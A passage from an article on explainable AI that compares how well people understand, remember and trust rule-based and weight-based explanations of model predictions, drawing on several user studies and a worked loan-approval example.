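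Other comparisons of rules and weights have given mixed results. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, cite a broader study in which LIME helped people predict a model's outputs more than rules did. In their own experiment, 340 people predicted how a neural network would classify wines or mushrooms, using a small decision tree, a list of weights or a mixture of both. These explanations described the whole model instead of a single prediction. When people could see the explanation, those using the tree for mushrooms were right 78.7% of the time, compared with 65.6% for those using weights. For wine, people using weights did better once the explanation was hidden.

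Bin Rawshan and colleagues also varied the complexity of the explanations. Some trees had up to two tests on a path and others up to three, while the lists had three or six weights. The difference had no significant effect, although one extra test is a small change compared with the dozens of conditions some methods add.

### Memory limits and reading time

Researchers often justify short rules by pointing to the limits of human memory. Koriche and colleagues cite psychological studies which found that people can hold about seven items in short-term memory but process only about four or five interacting variables at once.

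Neither number translates directly into a maximum rule length. Someone with a written rule can check one condition at a time and stop at the first that fails, without holding the whole rule in mind. The limit on interacting variables seems more relevant to weighted lists, where the reader has to add up the contributions. An item in memory can also be a group of smaller items. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the letters CIAFBINSA, which are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA. Similarly, "husband, married and male" may take up less memory than three unrelated conditions.

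In Bin Rawshan and colleagues' experiment, people who had learned from a decision tree were right only 63.9% of the time when they could no longer see it, for both wine and mushrooms. Hiding the weights made no significant difference to the people who used them. A loan officer who has to remember a rule may therefore gain more from a short one than an applicant who receives it in a letter.

Two experiments measured how long people take to use explanations of different lengths. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, showed people two, six or ten if-then lines about an alien's food preferences or medical treatment and asked them to check whether a recommendation followed from the lines. The aliens were imaginary so that participants could not rely on what they already knew. Each extra line added three to four seconds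 and made people less satisfied with the explanation. Accuracy also tended to fall, but after correction for the number of tests, the drop was statistically significant only in the medical version.

Lage and colleagues used two, five or ten lines and added two more tasks, which were predicting the recommendation and judging whether a change in the input would alter the answer. Each extra line added only about one second to the time people took, and length had no significant effect on accuracy. The task made more difference than length did. In the tests of length, questions about a changed input took 14 to 21 seconds longer than predictions, and people got more of them wrong.

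Participants in both experiments were told to put accuracy before speed, so difficult explanations may have slowed them down instead of causing errors. Both experiments also excluded people who failed the practice questions. In Lage and colleagues' tests of length, only 128 of 300 recruits remained, and the results probably left out people who struggle with rules.

A more basic limitation is that each line in these explanations was a separate rule. Given ten lines, a reader has to find the one that applies, but may have to check every condition in a ten-condition rule. The results therefore apply more to sets of rules than to long conjunctions, and neither experiment came close to the 28 conditions of the unmerged COMPAS rule.

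People say they prefer fewer reasons. In *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems*, a 2025 paper on automated scheduling, 127 people compared explanations for the timing of a meeting. Of the participants, 64% thought an explanation with two reasons was easier to understand than one with three, and 81% thought it was easier than one with four. The study did not test whether they understood the shorter explanation better.

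### Removing conditions or merging values

In *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026) separate the effect of dropping conditions from the effect of widening them. They taught 99 people to classify flowers, mushrooms and cacti, for example by whether a cactus grows slowly. For each kind, participants studied two examples with explanations, then classified six new cases without explanations.

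One group saw full explanations. Another saw explanations without the conditions that made no difference among the cases in the experiment, such as spiky leaves when every flower had them. A third saw explanations with merged values, such as "water or mud" in place of a single habitat, and a fourth saw explanations with both changes. Removing conditions resembles deletion, and merging values resembles widening a categorical condition in an inflated explanation.

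People who saw merged values classified more cases correctly than those who saw the full explanations. Removal alone did not significantly improve accuracy. People who saw both changes answered faster than those who saw full explanations or merged values alone, which suggests that removal saved time. None of the changes significantly affected how confident people felt. These results are tentative, because only 15 people saw removal alone and the overall effect on accuracy was barely significant (p = 0.049). But they suggest that widening a condition can help people even if it doesn't shorten the rule.

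Both changes preserved the correct classification of the cases in the experiment. Simplification that introduces errors may have a different effect. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) compared explanations at four levels of correctness and asked people to describe the AI's decision rule. 14 people succeeded at 100% correctness and 17 at 85%, but only four succeeded at 70% and two at 55%.

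At 85% correctness, only eight of the 17 people who described the rule correctly also predicted at least 80% of the AI's outputs, compared with 12 of 14 at full correctness. A few errors may therefore leave the general pattern visible but make it harder to apply. The study did not vary the precision threshold of a single rule, so designers can't use its figures to choose τ.

### Rules that people find convincing

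A rule can be easy to use without being convincing. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018) collected 1,002 judgments about which of two rules was more plausible, using pairs with similar coverage but different lengths. People tended to prefer the longer rule for mushrooms and for the quality of life in cities. Length made no significant difference for traffic accidents and films. In one pair, the short rule called a mushroom edible if it smelled of anise, while the long one listed gill size, stalk surface, number of rings and spore colour.

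Part of this preference may come from misreading "and". "Friends and colleagues" usually includes people who are only one or the other, so some readers may think an extra condition makes a rule apply more widely. Fürnkranz and colleagues repeated the test with questions that screened out people who misunderstood the word. The preference for longer rules disappeared for cities and weakened for mushrooms. They also cite a 1993 study in which medical experts rejected rules from a decision tree as too short.

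Deleting redundant conditions could thus make a rule less convincing even if its coverage and precision stay the same. Someone who wants to predict the model's output does not need these conditions, however, because they exclude no instances.

Readers may also undervalue wide coverage. Fürnkranz and colleagues told some participants how many films each rule matched and how often it predicted the true rating (its precision). Participants preferred more precise rules, but coverage had no significant effect on their preferences. In one pair, one rule matched 995 films and was right for 52% of them, while the other matched 55 and was right for 53%. A method that doubles a rule's coverage may therefore need to show readers which extra cases the rule covers, instead of just reporting a larger percentage.

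A convincing explanation can do harm when someone is deciding whether to trust a model. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that rules and examples often made people rely more on AI predictions, including wrong ones. The length of an explanation may also affect over-reliance. Lage and colleagues cite a study of medical decision support in which very detailed explanations increased trust but led to over-reliance, while short explanations, or none, prevented over-reliance but reduced trust.

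A shorter rule also does not explain why its conditions matter. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), which used loan applications, 12 participants found rules useful and easy to understand, but 12 said the rules lacked understandable reasoning.

A short rule can omit something that a reader would want to know. The lender's rule {a, b} does not mention c, although the model gives c two points. If c recorded the applicant's sex, someone who saw only {a, b} could not tell that the model used it. The equally precise rule {a, c} would reveal this. An auditor looking for bias therefore needs more than one rule, however short and wide the first one is.

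### Several narrow rules instead of one wide rule

For the lender's model, three rules describe every approval. The rule {a, b} covers four of the sixteen combinations, {a, c} adds two more, and {b, c, d} adds the last one. Together they have seven conditions and no exceptions. The single rule {a} is much shorter but gets three combinations wrong.

Ribeiro and colleagues choose sets of anchors in a similar way. Their program repeatedly picks the anchor that covers the most validation records not yet covered. The resulting set always covers at least 63% as many records as the best possible set of the same size.

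For boosted trees on the recidivism data, the average anchor covered 4.8% of people, while ten chosen anchors covered about 50%. Ten average anchors would cover at most 48% if they never overlapped, and about 39% if they overlapped only by chance. The chosen anchors must therefore have overlapped little and been at least slightly wider than average. A single precise rule could hardly cover as many people, because Ribeiro and colleagues balanced the two classes in this dataset, and the rule would have to describe nearly everyone in one class.

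The 50% figure comes from a simulated user who applies every anchor correctly. A real reader given ten anchors would have 30 to 50 conditions to check if they were like the two recidivism anchors that the paper prints, which have three and five conditions. If each extra rule took one to four seconds, as each extra line did in the experiments with aliens, going from one anchor to ten would add about 9 to 34 seconds per case. Students in the 2018 study needed 14.4 seconds with one recidivism anchor.

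The set may also be less precise than its members. Suppose two rules for the same prediction each cover 10% of inputs with a precision of 0.95. If they cover the same correct cases but entirely different exceptions, together they cover 10.5% of inputs with a precision of about 0.905. Choosing rules that overlap little makes this less likely, but anchors with opposite predictions can still conflict where they overlap.

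The 2018 study gave people at most two anchors. With the second, students answered about 20 percentage points more cases on both datasets, but their precision fell a lot on Adult and a little on recidivism. No one has yet tested whether people could use ten anchors as well as the simulated user did. Someone who regularly has to predict the model's decisions might find the extra reading worthwhile, and a program could help by showing only the rules that match each case. An applicant checking a single decision would gain little from nine more anchors.
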